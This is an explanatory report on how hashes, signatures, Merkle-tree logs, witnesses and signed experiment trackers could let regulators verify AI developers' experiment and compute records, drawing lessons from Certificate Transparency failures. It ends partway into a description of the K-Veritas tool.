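# Tamper-evident experiment logs and compute usage records as evidence of AI research activity

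## What experiment and compute records are meant to prove

AI developers keep two kinds of research records. An experiment log lists the programs that researchers, or AI agents working for them, have run, with the settings and results. A compute usage record lists which chips those programs occupied and for how long. Developers keep both for their own reasons, mostly to reproduce results and to divide a limited supply of expensive chips among teams.

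Several proposals from 2026 would also use the same records as evidence. An auditor, a regulator or a foreign government would consult them to learn how many experiments a developer ran, how much compute the experiments used and how much of the work AI systems did. The *operator* is the developer or data centre owner whose activity the records cover, and the *verifier* is the outsider who checks them. A company may have good reason to deceive a regulator about which team used its chips, even though it has little reason to deceive itself.

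### The figures a developer might report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. Metric 12 is the closest to compute records. It measures how a company divides its compute among pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic). Inference means running a trained model. Research agents use internal inference, so if AI is taking over research, that share should grow relative to the compute that serves customers.

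Chan and colleagues think the raw data mostly exist. They expect that frontier companies already track compute meticulously, because it is expensive and a large pre-training run needs months of planning and dedicated hardware. The main difficulty they name is deciding which category each piece of work belongs to. They suggest using one automatic classifier to tag cluster jobs and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. Even honest figures may not be comparable between companies, since they organise their research differently.

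They also warn that outsiders might find it hard to verify numbers that companies collect about themselves, for example if a company understates its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent third parties corroborate the results, or that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol.

Developers can also have motives to overstate how much AI contributes to their research. A company that sells coding agents benefits if customers believe the agents already do its own research, and a company that is raising money benefits if investors believe progress is about to speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed to Anthropic's statement, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for research acceleration due to AI, roughly a doubling of the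 earlier pace. An investor could take that as a promise and a regulator as a warning. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which would make the statement an understatement. There is no sign that Anthropic shaded it either way, but a developer can have motives to overstate and to understate at the same time, with different readers in mind.

Anthropic has also started to publish such figures. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gave a snapshot of three measures, including compute allocation. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the post, reports that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, and that safety work took 6% of research compute in one week of July. The summary adds that checking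 the compute figure from outside would require published definitions of the categories and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of the workloads.

The post, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is probably right for total compute, since whoever sells or rents out the chips sends a bill, but it is less clearly right for how the compute is divided among uses. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Invoices can confirm the $8.9 billion but not the share that went to serving customers, which depends on how the company sorts its own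 workloads.

### What outsiders can see now

Without access to records, outsiders have to estimate compute use, and they can be well off. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point on the same day. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he conceded that disclosure has a competitive downside, which is why the large laboratories usually keep such numbers secret.

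Public evidence constrains compute estimates only loosely, as this correction shows. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, posted the figure on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Vladimir_Nesov halved an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000 (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). To make the new number fit, Nesov changed several assumptions: the number format used in the arithmetic, how fully the chips were used, and how much text the model was trained on per parameter. Outsiders can't observe any of these directly, and another combination might fit about as well.

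Estimates of a company's total compute have similar gaps. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity as electrical power, and *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI is unsure whether these figures include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

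Giving evaluators privileged access solves part of the problem. The evaluation group METR saw a large amount of internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Any record system for AI research therefore has to let somebody check the record later, even though almost nobody is allowed to read it now.

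### What the rules require, and a proposal that goes further

The legal duties that Chan and colleagues mention are limited. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Their descriptions of these two laws don't mention a list of experiments or how long a developer would have to keep one.

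Compute thresholds narrow the coverage further. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP of training compute a starting point for regulation, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Both thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model, so a developer could run tens of thousands of small experiments without any of them coming near either threshold.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a much stricter setting, an international agreement that bans some AI research outright, and catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance. One is "recordkeeping and disclosure on request", which would require organisations with the skill and resources to break the rules to keep an auditable record of their important activities and hand over selected parts when inspectors ask. The record might include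 meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads, and inspectors could compare it with what they can observe themselves, such as product releases. In one variant, the organisation would keep a cryptographically signed ledger of its code for later audit. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors.

Scher judges recordkeeping easier to implement than placing full-time auditors inside the organisation, and likely more palatable, but weaker as evidence. In an informal order of priority, it ranks tenth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations, while embedded auditors rank second. Records are weaker evidence because an auditor on site can notice work that nobody wrote down, while an inspector who requests records receives only what the organisation chose to write and keep. The organisation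 can also edit the records before it answers the request.

### An invented developer with something to hide

Suppose a developer has 10,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI work, for 90 days. That makes 21.6 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it was busy. Large training runs take 60% of the total. Another 20% goes to 43,200 experiments, which average 100 GPU-hours each. Research agents use 10% for internal inference, and the last 10% is idle.

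The developer wants to hide half of its experiments. It might be trying to evade a limit on research compute like the one *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes, while making regular disclosures to show that it is complying. The 21,600 experiments it wants to hide used 2.16 million GPU-hours, a tenth of the cluster's capacity, and the developer has to account for those hours some other way in its false records.

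| Millions of GPU-hours | True use | Entries deleted | Moved to idle | Moved to training | Merged in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 12.96 | 12.96 | 12.96 | 15.12 | 12.96 |
| Experiments | 4.32 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 4.32 |
| Internal inference | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Idle | 2.16 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Total | 21.60 | 19.44 | 21.60 | 21.60 | 21.60 |
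| Number of experiments shown | 43,200 | 21,600 | 21,600 | 21,600 | 21,600 |

Simply deleting the entries is the easiest method to detect, because the remaining GPU-hours total less than 10,000 chips supply in 90 days. The other three versions match the expected total. Doubling the idle time might raise questions, but Dean and Larsen count hot spares, downtime and newly installed racks as idle, so a developer could attribute the increase to any of them. Merging the entries in pairs leaves every GPU-hour in its proper category and changes only the number of entries.

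Merging works because "experiment" has no fixed size. A *job* is a unit of work submitted to the cluster's scheduler, which assigns chips. A *run* is one execution of a program, and a job may contain several. An *experiment* is one or more runs meant to answer a research question. A researcher looking for the best of twelve learning rates might submit twelve jobs with one run each, or a single job that tries all twelve, and most people would call either one experiment. If the single job crashes halfway and restarts, that adds a run but not an experiment. Job accounting, the scheduler's own bookkeeping, counts jobs, while signed experiment records are created by a tool for each run. No software counts research questions, so a verifier who asks for the number of experiments needs to agree beforehand on what the operator will count.

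Compute figures need the same care. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP means multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour, by the chip's peak speed, and by utilisation, the fraction of that peak the program achieves. In its work on Chinese developers' spending, Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip and assumes a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35. With those values, the invented developer's 12.96 million training hours come to between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If all of those hours went into one model, even an honest record of GPU-hours would not show whether the model crossed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

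### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestations

Four cryptographic tools recur in proposals for making records trustworthy.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash.

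A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the signature from the data and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature against the data. This check shows who signed the data and that it has not changed since. It does not show when they signed it, so an operator can write a record in June, date it March and still give it a valid signature.

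A *commitment* shows that a record existed by a certain date. The operator publishes a hash of the record and keeps the record private. Months later it reveals the record to a verifier, who recomputes the hash and compares. In practice the operator first attaches a long random number r to the record m and publishes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Without r, a short record would be easy to guess. If m were only the number of experiments, a competitor could hash every whole number up to 100,000 and see which one matched. With r, the published hash reveals nothing useful about the record, and the operator still cannot find a different record that matches it. Anthropic and its competitors, which insist on secrecy, could therefore publish a 64-character hash each day without revealing trade secrets.

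An *attestation* is a signed statement by a device or service about its own state or something it observed. For instance, a chip might sign a statement of its internal software version with a key that the manufacturer built into it. The verifier then relies on the manufacturer, and on the operator being unable to extract the key, instead of on the operator's word.

### Five ways a record can mislead

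At the end of the 90 days, the hypothetical developer must give a verifier its log. It could attempt five kinds of deception.

A developer can make a *false entry*, such as recording 40 GPU-hours for a run that took 400, or recording that a person launched a job when an agent did. It can commit an *omission* by never entering the 21,600 experiments. It can make a *later alteration*, keeping an honest log at first and editing it once the inspectors have announced what they want to see. It can keep *different copies for different readers*, which cryptographers call a split view, and show the full log to a financial auditor who has to approve the compute bill but a shorter one to the regulator. Finally, it can use a *wrong label*, logging every experiment with its true GPU-hours but listing half of them under "training" or "evaluation".

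Cryptography can detect later alteration and split views because both can be checked by testing whether two sets of bytes are identical. Suppose the developer publishes a hash of its log every night. If it edits a first-month entry in the third month, the edited log no longer matches the hash published in the first. Such a log is *tamper-evident*, meaning that a verifier can detect changes but nothing prevents them. A signature alone would not be enough, since the developer holds the key and can sign the edited version too. Split views can be detected in the same way, but only if the two readers compare hashes. If the regulator and the financial auditor never do, each may hold a different log that matches its own hash.

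The remaining deceptions concern whether the record matches what happened in the data centre, which a hash cannot show. A false record and a log with half its entries missing can both have valid hashes, and a signature on either would verify. Cryptographers would call the log with missing entries sound, but it lacks *completeness*, the property that everything that should be in a record is in it.

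The tools do help indirectly. A developer that commits its log every night has to decide on any false entries before it knows what the verifier will ask for or what other evidence will turn up, and it cannot fix a poor one afterwards. Numbering the entries in sequence exposes deletions, but not experiments that were never numbered. Attestation can make entries harder to falsify by having a device write them instead of an employee. However, the device can record only what it observes, and attestation doesn't help with chips that lack such a device.

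Labels are the most awkward, because people may honestly disagree about them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up even when companies adjust or reframe their work to escape it. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet this test, but they do not recommend it, partly because it would leave companies no compute for safety research outside the limit. Any narrower definition leaves borderline cases, which a developer can describe in whatever way puts them on the convenient side. Dean and Larsen would have the company describe a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30 at a time and weighted by compute, and have a third party audit the whole. They still list misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, since it can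 happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

The verifier needs a second source to detect omissions and false entries. It can use *reconciliation*, comparing independent records of the same activity to find gaps, or *re-execution*, repeating a recorded computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. How much these checks catch depends on how much the developer hides. Dean and Larsen argue that an audit with extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if the company is trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the invented developer's missing 10% would be detected, but the same developer could pass if it hid only a quarter of its experiments, or 5% of its compute.

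Much less compute than that may matter. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At the utilisation rates above, 10^21 FLOP takes about 800 to 1,900 GPU-hours, as much as 8 to 19 of the invented developer's average experiments. That is less than 0.01% of the cluster's GPU-hours over the 90 days, so comparing totals has no realistic chance of detecting it.

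## How Certificate Transparency exposes a rewritten log

A verifier looking for experiments too small to appear in a cluster's totals has to read the log entry by entry, and first needs to know that nobody has edited it. The web has the largest working example of a log with that assurance. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts one from any authority it trusts. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can therefore issue a site's certificate to someone who doesn't control the site, and that person can then impersonate it.

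*Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) recounts how Certificate Transparency has addressed this problem since 2013. Certificate authorities enter the certificates they issue in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for version 2.0, makes clear that the logs only let the people affected by a bad certificate find out about it, and don't stop an authority from issuing one.

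A log's operator might also be dishonest and, for example, delete an entry to protect a certificate authority it colludes with. The design that exposes such a deletion goes back to a 1991 proposal for dating documents.

### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. A researcher fills its sewn-in, numbered pages in order and leaves none blank, so anyone who adds an entry later leaves traces. A notary's regular stamp makes the dates more credible. Digital files show no such traces. A timestamping service could keep a document private by receiving only its hash, adding the time and signing the result, but a customer could still persuade the service to sign a false date.

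A timestamping service can link its timestamps by including in each one the hash submitted by the previous customer and a hash of the links before that. The service can't later add a document to last month's sequence, because other customers already hold last month's timestamps and none of them depends on that document's hash.

Without the signatures and customer names, this is a *hash chain*. Let e1 to e4 be the log entries for the invented developer's first four experiments, and H the hash function:

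- h1 = H(e1)
- h2 = H(h1 ‖ e2)
- h3 = H(h2 ‖ e3)
- h4 = H(h3 ‖ e4)

The last hash, h4, fixes the content and order of all four entries. If e2 records 400 GPU-hours and someone changes it to 40, h2 changes, and so do h3 and h4, since each is computed using the hash before it. Anyone who kept the old h4 can recompute the chain and see that the new h4 doesn't match.

If only the developer has h4, the chain offers no protection. The developer can edit e2, recompute the three hashes that follow and present a valid chain. A laptop can easily do the same for 43,200 entries. Haber and Stornetta recognised that a service could also fabricate a long false chain in their scheme, but a doubtful reader can ask the next customer to produce their timestamp, then the one after that, so the forger needs all of them to cooperate. This check isn't possible when the developer is the only customer of its own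 log.

Publishing a log's current hash in a newspaper can also expose a rewrite. Surety, a company that has used a hash-based time-stamping scheme since 1995, prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). A forger would have to replace the printed copies in homes and libraries.

Like any commitment, a timestamp doesn't rule out that the document is years older, so Haber and Stornetta treat a stamp only as evidence against back-dating. They make an exception where stamping is part of creating the record, as with a telephone switch that cannot place a call without a link from the previous one. An AI developer could imitate this by deriving each run's random seed from the latest published hash, which would show that the run started after publication. The verifier would still need re-execution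 to confirm that the run used the seed.

### When the attacker keeps the log

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a late-1990s design for a machine that keeps its own log and only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. The two computers start with a shared secret key. After using the key to authenticate each entry, the machine hashes it to get the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over later finds only the current key and cannot forge earlier entries, because nobody can run a hash backwards. The intruder can still delete earlier entries, but the trusted computer notices at the next contact.

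The scheme protects only entries written before a break-in, because afterward the intruder controls what the machine writes. This severely limits its use for a developer's experiment log, since the developer has a motive to falsify the log, controls the machine from the first day, and can keep a copy of every key. The scheme would still protect existing records against an outside intruder or an employee who gained access later.

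Schneier and Kelsey also let separate machines record each other's latest hashes. Rewriting one log then means rewriting the others. Two competing AI developers could exchange hashes this way.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's keeper is dishonest from the start. The keeper signs a new commitment to the whole log after every entry. Auditors, at least one of them incorruptible, collect these commitments and demand two kinds of proof: that a particular entry is still in the log, and that the current log begins with the same entries as an earlier version. The design requires auditing because a keeper that knows nobody will ever check a commitment can alter whatever that commitment covers.

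With a hash chain, these audits require large proofs, because each proof has to pass through every entry in between. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was present took an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. Crosby and Wallach's tree needed about 3 KB for the same proof.

### Proofs from a tree of four entries

A *Merkle tree* hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) had already added such trees to linked timestamps, and Laurie and colleagues describe the tree in Certificate Transparency as essentially Crosby and Wallach's. With the same four entries it looks like this:

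```
          root
         /    \
        p      q
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      e1  e2 e3  e4
```

Here a = H(0 ‖ e1), and b, c and d are computed the same way from the other entries. Then p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d) and root = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. In Certificate Transparency, the result is called a signed tree head.

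An *inclusion proof* shows that one entry is in the log. Suppose that the verifier has the signed root and the developer has handed over e3. The developer also sends d and p, and the verifier does the rest:

1. Compute c from e3.
2. Compute q from c and d.
3. Compute the root from p and q, and compare it with the signed one.

If the developer had changed a single digit of e3, c would be different, and nobody knows a practical way to find other values of d and p that lead back to the same root. The verifier learns almost nothing about the other entries, but d is the hash of a single entry, so each entry should include a random number, as a commitment does, to keep the verifier from guessing its contents.

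A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the verifier kept the signed root from when the log had three entries. e3 had no entry to pair with then, so the old root was H(1 ‖ p ‖ c). The developer now sends c, d and p. The verifier first computes H(1 ‖ p ‖ c) and compares it with the old root. If they match, p and c are the hashes of the original three entries. The verifier then computes q from c and d, and the new root from p and q. If this matches too, the first three entries are unchanged and e4 is the only addition.

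Suppose the developer edited e2 in the meantime, which changed b and therefore p. If it sends the original p, the verifier's result won't match the new root. If it sends the altered p, the result won't match the old root.

Proofs grow slowly because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. The developer's 43,200 entries fall between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536), so an inclusion proof needs at most 16 hashes of 32 bytes, or 512 bytes. Laurie and colleagues' upper bound for a consistency proof is one hash more, or 544 bytes. A hash chain would still work at this size, since 43,200 hashes take up only 1.4 MB. The tree becomes important if the developer logs every action of its research agents, which could produce many millions of entries.

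Computing power is no obstacle either. On one core of a 2.4 GHz processor, Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events per second, with signatures taking 83% of the processing time. Moving the signatures to other processors would have raised the rate to 10,500 events per second. At the slower rate, the invented developer could log its 90 days of experiments in 25 seconds. Crosby and Wallach's test log of 80 million events occupied 14.0 GB, and the tree added 13.6 GB.

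Crosby and Wallach also attached a summary to each node of the tree, for example whether any entry below it carries a certain flag. An auditor who asks for all flagged entries then receives a list and a proof that none is missing. A developer could use this to show a regulator every entry labelled "experiment" while keeping the others private. The proof would cover only entries in the log and would rely on the developer's own labels.

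### Witnesses and split views

Both kinds of proof start from a root that the verifier obtained earlier or independently. If the developer supplies all the roots on the day of the audit, it can rebuild the tree beforehand and pass every test. A *witness* is an outside party that prevents this by storing or co-signing the log's state as it grows.

A witness can check the log without seeing any entries. Every night the developer could send it the new root, the number of entries and a consistency proof from the previous night. The witness would check the proof against the root it had stored and sign the new root only if the proof was valid. After that, the developer can't rewrite those entries without the witness's help. It can still change the current day's entries, about 480 on average, until it sends that day's root.

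A split view is harder to catch, because the developer can keep two logs, one for the financial auditor and one for the regulator. It only adds entries to each, so both readers receive valid consistency proofs for months. When they compare signed roots for the same number of entries, they find two different hashes, both signed by the developer. If their roots cover different numbers of entries, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two, which the developer cannot produce.

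A log run by the certificate company TrustAsia failed this test in 2020. On 4 November the company signed a root for 228,935 entries and, about two hours later, one for 455,962. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported the same day that no valid consistency proof connected the two roots. Ayer runs a service that monitors the logs, and the entries it had downloaded gave a different root for the first 228,935. Kurt Roeckx, who kept a separate collection of roots, added that the log had passed that size two weeks earlier. The timestamp on the inconsistent root was within a second of the timestamp on a normal root for 454,600 entries.

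TrustAsia traced the fault to a copy of the system it had made for stress tests. A wrong network address had connected a test machine to the live system, and a few entries meant for the live database went to the test database instead. Within two weeks, Chrome's team decided to retire the affected logs. The two signed roots were sufficient evidence that the log had failed, whether or not anyone accepted TrustAsia's explanation.

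Detection depended on outsiders who had kept the roots. The original plan had browsers exchange roots with each other, a process called gossip, but left the mechanism for a later document. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) reports that the attempt to write that document ended without a result and that, as far as its author knows, no browser ever implemented gossip. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade auditing by showing different clients different views, so each log has to be treated as a trusted third party. Specialised monitors can compare roots, but an ordinary browser still relies on the log operators and on whoever checks them.

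Co-signing by witnesses would reduce that reliance. *Follow up from weekly meet*, Dahlberg's post to the mailing list of the transparency-log project Sigsum, illustrates this with the dispute between Apple and the FBI over a locked iPhone. If Apple had to list every software update in a public log, outsiders could notice one made to unlock a phone. A phone in an investigator's hands is isolated and can't compare its view of the log with anyone else's, but it can reject an update whose log entry lacks the witnesses' signatures. An auditor who reads a developer's log in a secure room, without a network connection, is in much the same position. Dahlberg describes co-signing as something the project is still promoting, so there is much less experience with it than with certificate logs.

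### How certificate logs have failed

Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, an October 2025 talk, counted 23 failures since 2016, of which 16 ended the log's use.

| What happened | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Operator never added entries it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added entries too late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent signed roots | 4 | 4 |
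| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| Entry that did not match its hash | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised private key | 1 | 1 |

Most of the causes Ayer lists are engineering faults, such as unsuitable databases or software that accepted certificates before storing them safely. One was a security compromise, and four are unknown, though Ayer thinks the same kind of software was probably responsible. None of the 23 is listed as an operator's deliberate attempt to rewrite its log. The record is therefore good evidence that monitors catch inconsistencies, but it provides little evidence of how an operator would behave if it knew the checks and was trying to avoid them.

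Even a tiny fault can make a log unusable. DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed in the summer of 2021 because one bit had flipped in the hash of entry 65,562,066 before DigiCert signed the root. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes how the monitor raised an alert and how Ayer found the fault by flipping the bits of the correct hash one at a time. DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have needed either a different certificate that produced the faulty hash or a second root for a log size it had already signed.

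Websites were unaffected, because browsers require each certificate to carry receipts from several logs. This redundancy also lets browser makers be strict. When DigiCert reported that somebody might have stolen another log's private key, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* explained that Chrome cannot tell accidental from intentional misbehaviour and treats nearly every incident as intentional. If an AI developer kept only one experiment log, a regulator that accepted a flipped bit as an excuse would let dishonest developers use it too, but a regulator that rejected it might punish an honest developer for a memory error. Writing every entry to two or more separately operated logs would make a strict rule fairer.

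The missing entries come from a compromise in the design. Certificate authorities issue certificates within seconds and don't want to wait for a new root, so a log operator replies to each submission with a signed promise to add it soon. Browsers check the promise but not whether the operator kept it. Educated Guesswork points out that a dishonest authority could get an unlogged certificate accepted if two log operators colluded with it, or three if the certificate was valid for more than 180 days.

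Chrome later checks a small sample of these promises against Google's own knowledge of the logs. In March 2025 these checks found a significant number of promised certificates missing from two DigiCert logs, and Chrome retired both, as DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*. In July Chrome also retired Yeti 2025 after what Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, called unrecoverable errors. The same month Cloudflare withdrew its application for a new group of logs because one had missing data. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, at first credited Chrome's team with finding the problem, but a member of that team replied that Ayer had found it.

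Ayer recommends that operators issue a receipt only after they have signed and stored a root. AI developers could adopt this easily, since a delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an experiment that takes 100 GPU-hours.

### What a log costs to run

A newer design made certificate logs much cheaper to run by publishing the tree as ordinary files that any web server or storage service can deliver. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the new kind as operating. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* opposes the change and disputes Let's Encrypt's claim that the old logs cost close to seven figures a year. It estimates that their database infrastructure should cost at most $100,000 to $200,000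 on Amazon's cloud and less than $20,000 on dedicated hardware.

The new logs take little hardware or money to run. In April 2026, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that one of them, Tuscolo, used two processor cores, 300 MB of memory and 260 GiB of disk space. Valsorda had earlier put its cost at $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth, and has since called the original estimates far too conservative. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that a small independent company, IPng Networks, has also begun to run logs.

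Yeti 2022 had over 65 million entries when it failed, about 1,500 times as many as the invented developer would write in 90 days. The main expense for an experiment log would probably be staff. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks availability, inclusion and consistency, with some checks in near real time, and security engineers on rotation who aim to respond within 24 hours.

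### An experiment works whether or not anyone logs it

Certificate authorities log certificates because an unlogged one is of little use on the public web. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would give authorities and site owners a strong motive to log them. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* says that Chrome's policy now requires authorities to log all public certificates, and that DigiCert's customers have been unable to opt out since 1 June 2026.

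An experiment doesn't need anyone's approval to be useful. A test of twelve learning rates shows the researcher which one is best even if the run isn't logged, and the developer can use the result in its next model. In this respect, most AI experiments are more like private certificates than public ones. Chrome's logging rule doesn't apply to private certificates, and DigiCert tells customers they can use them to stay out of the public logs if they don't need public browsers to trust the certificates.

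A regulator could put some pressure on developers to log by refusing to consider unlogged experiments as evidence, for example of a model's safety. A developer would then have a reason to log the experiments it wants to show, but not the ones it wants to hide. The cluster's scheduler could reject every job without a log receipt, which would be closer to what browsers do, but the developer controls the scheduler and can switch the check off.

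Experiment logs also have no equivalent of the domain owner, who knows which certificates they requested and can recognise a false one. Even this takes effort, and Dahlberg cites an unexpected certificate for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 as a reminder that a working monitor is not always easy to set up. With an experiment, the people who know whether an entry is true usually work for the developer. Crosby and Wallach assume that clients behave correctly while submitting an event, and their system protects the event from then on. Here the same company is both the client and the keeper of the log, so it can lie when it submits an event, which is the one point where their system depends on trust.

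A recent design for AI records has the same weakness. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a system that turns each event into a fixed-length set of hashes, signs it and adds it to a hash chain or Merkle tree. Kao proves that an attacker without the signing key can't forge a record, but a developer falsifying its own log has the key, and Kao leaves compromised keys to future work. Kao also proves that two different histories can't end in the same hash, a property called non-equivocation in the paper. This doesn't prevent split views, because the developer can sign two histories with different final hashes and show one to each reader. Exposing a split view takes an outside anchor, which Kao assumes exists.

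Keeping the experiment log secret weakens the checks further. Anyone can download a certificate log and recompute its root, which is how Ayer's monitor caught the problem in Yeti 2022. The witnesses of an experiment log would see only roots, entry counts and consistency proofs. They could confirm that experiments logged in the first month were still in the log in the third. But a co-signed root can't reveal the 21,600 experiments that the developer never entered. To find them, the verifier would need a tool that counts runs as they start, and some assurance that the developer can't start runs without it.

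## How K-Veritas signs experiments and counts runs

Many AI researchers already use experiment trackers, such as Weights & Biases (W&B) and MLflow, that list runs as they start. The trackers store each run's settings, loss curves and results so that researchers can compare runs. A verifier who wanted to count the invented developer's 43,200 experiments would probably ask for the tracker's records first.

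People who log runs to an experiment tracker can also delete them. W&B's documentation page *Delete runs* explains how to do this through the app or with a script. Users can first filter runs by status, tag or search pattern, so deleting 21,600 of them would take little work. Nobody can reuse a deleted run's ID, but this helps only a verifier who already knows the ID. Hugging Face's *Python API for Managing Runs* describes similar functions for another tracker, Trackio, including one that moves runs between projects.

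These features make sense for research, which produces many crashed and misconfigured runs that researchers don't want to see again. But a sceptical reader does want to see them, because a result is much weaker evidence if it is the best of a hundred settings than if it came from the only setting tried.

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, published in May 2026 and revised in October, Keita and Homan (2026) propose that conferences ask for a different kind of record. Their software, K-Veritas, runs on the author's machine, but an outside server signs the records it produces.

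Keita and Homan call the goal *experiment nonrepudiation*. A reported result has this property if a tamper-evident record ties its numbers to a computation that ran, and the author cannot later alter or deny that record. Reproducibility is separate and concerns whether someone else could run the experiment again. To show how little a reviewer can tell from a paper alone, Keita and Homan printed two tables of accuracy scores, neither from a real training run, and asked readers which one was real.

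### Six requirements for a signed experiment

Keita and Homan list six properties that any system of this kind must have:

- *Passivity*: the observer, meaning the program that makes the record, must not change the computation.
- *Data blindness*: the observer must never access the dataset, though it may record the dataset's size.
- *Execution-binding*: the record must tie the reported numbers to one particular execution, with hardware activity that fits the claim.
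- *Tamper-evidence*: a change to any field, even to one character of the printed output, must invalidate the signature.
- *Author-key separation*: somebody other than the author must hold the signing key.
- *Independent verifiability*: anyone must be able to check the record with a public key, without trusting the author.

In their comparison with existing tools, W&B and MLflow neither tie a result to a run nor stop the author from changing the record.

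### One run, from command to signature

A researcher who would normally type `python train.py` uses three commands instead:

```
kveritas init
kveritas run -- python train.py
kveritas seal --output report.pdf
```

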